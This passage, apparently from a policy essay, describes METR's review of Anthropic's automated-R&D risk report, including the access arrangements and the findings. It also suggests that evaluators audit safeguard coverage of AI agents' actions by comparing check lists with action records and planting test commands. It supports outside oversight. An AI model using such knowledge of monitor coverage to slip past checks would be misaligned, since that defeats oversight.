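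Companies can give evaluators better access, as Anthropic did by sharing extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could remove only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether anything important to its conclusions was missing. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review examined how much AI was speeding up research, so it did not settle how many of the agents' actions the safeguards cover. An evaluator with similar access could find out by comparing the company's list of checks with its records of what the agents did, and by planting a few test commands.
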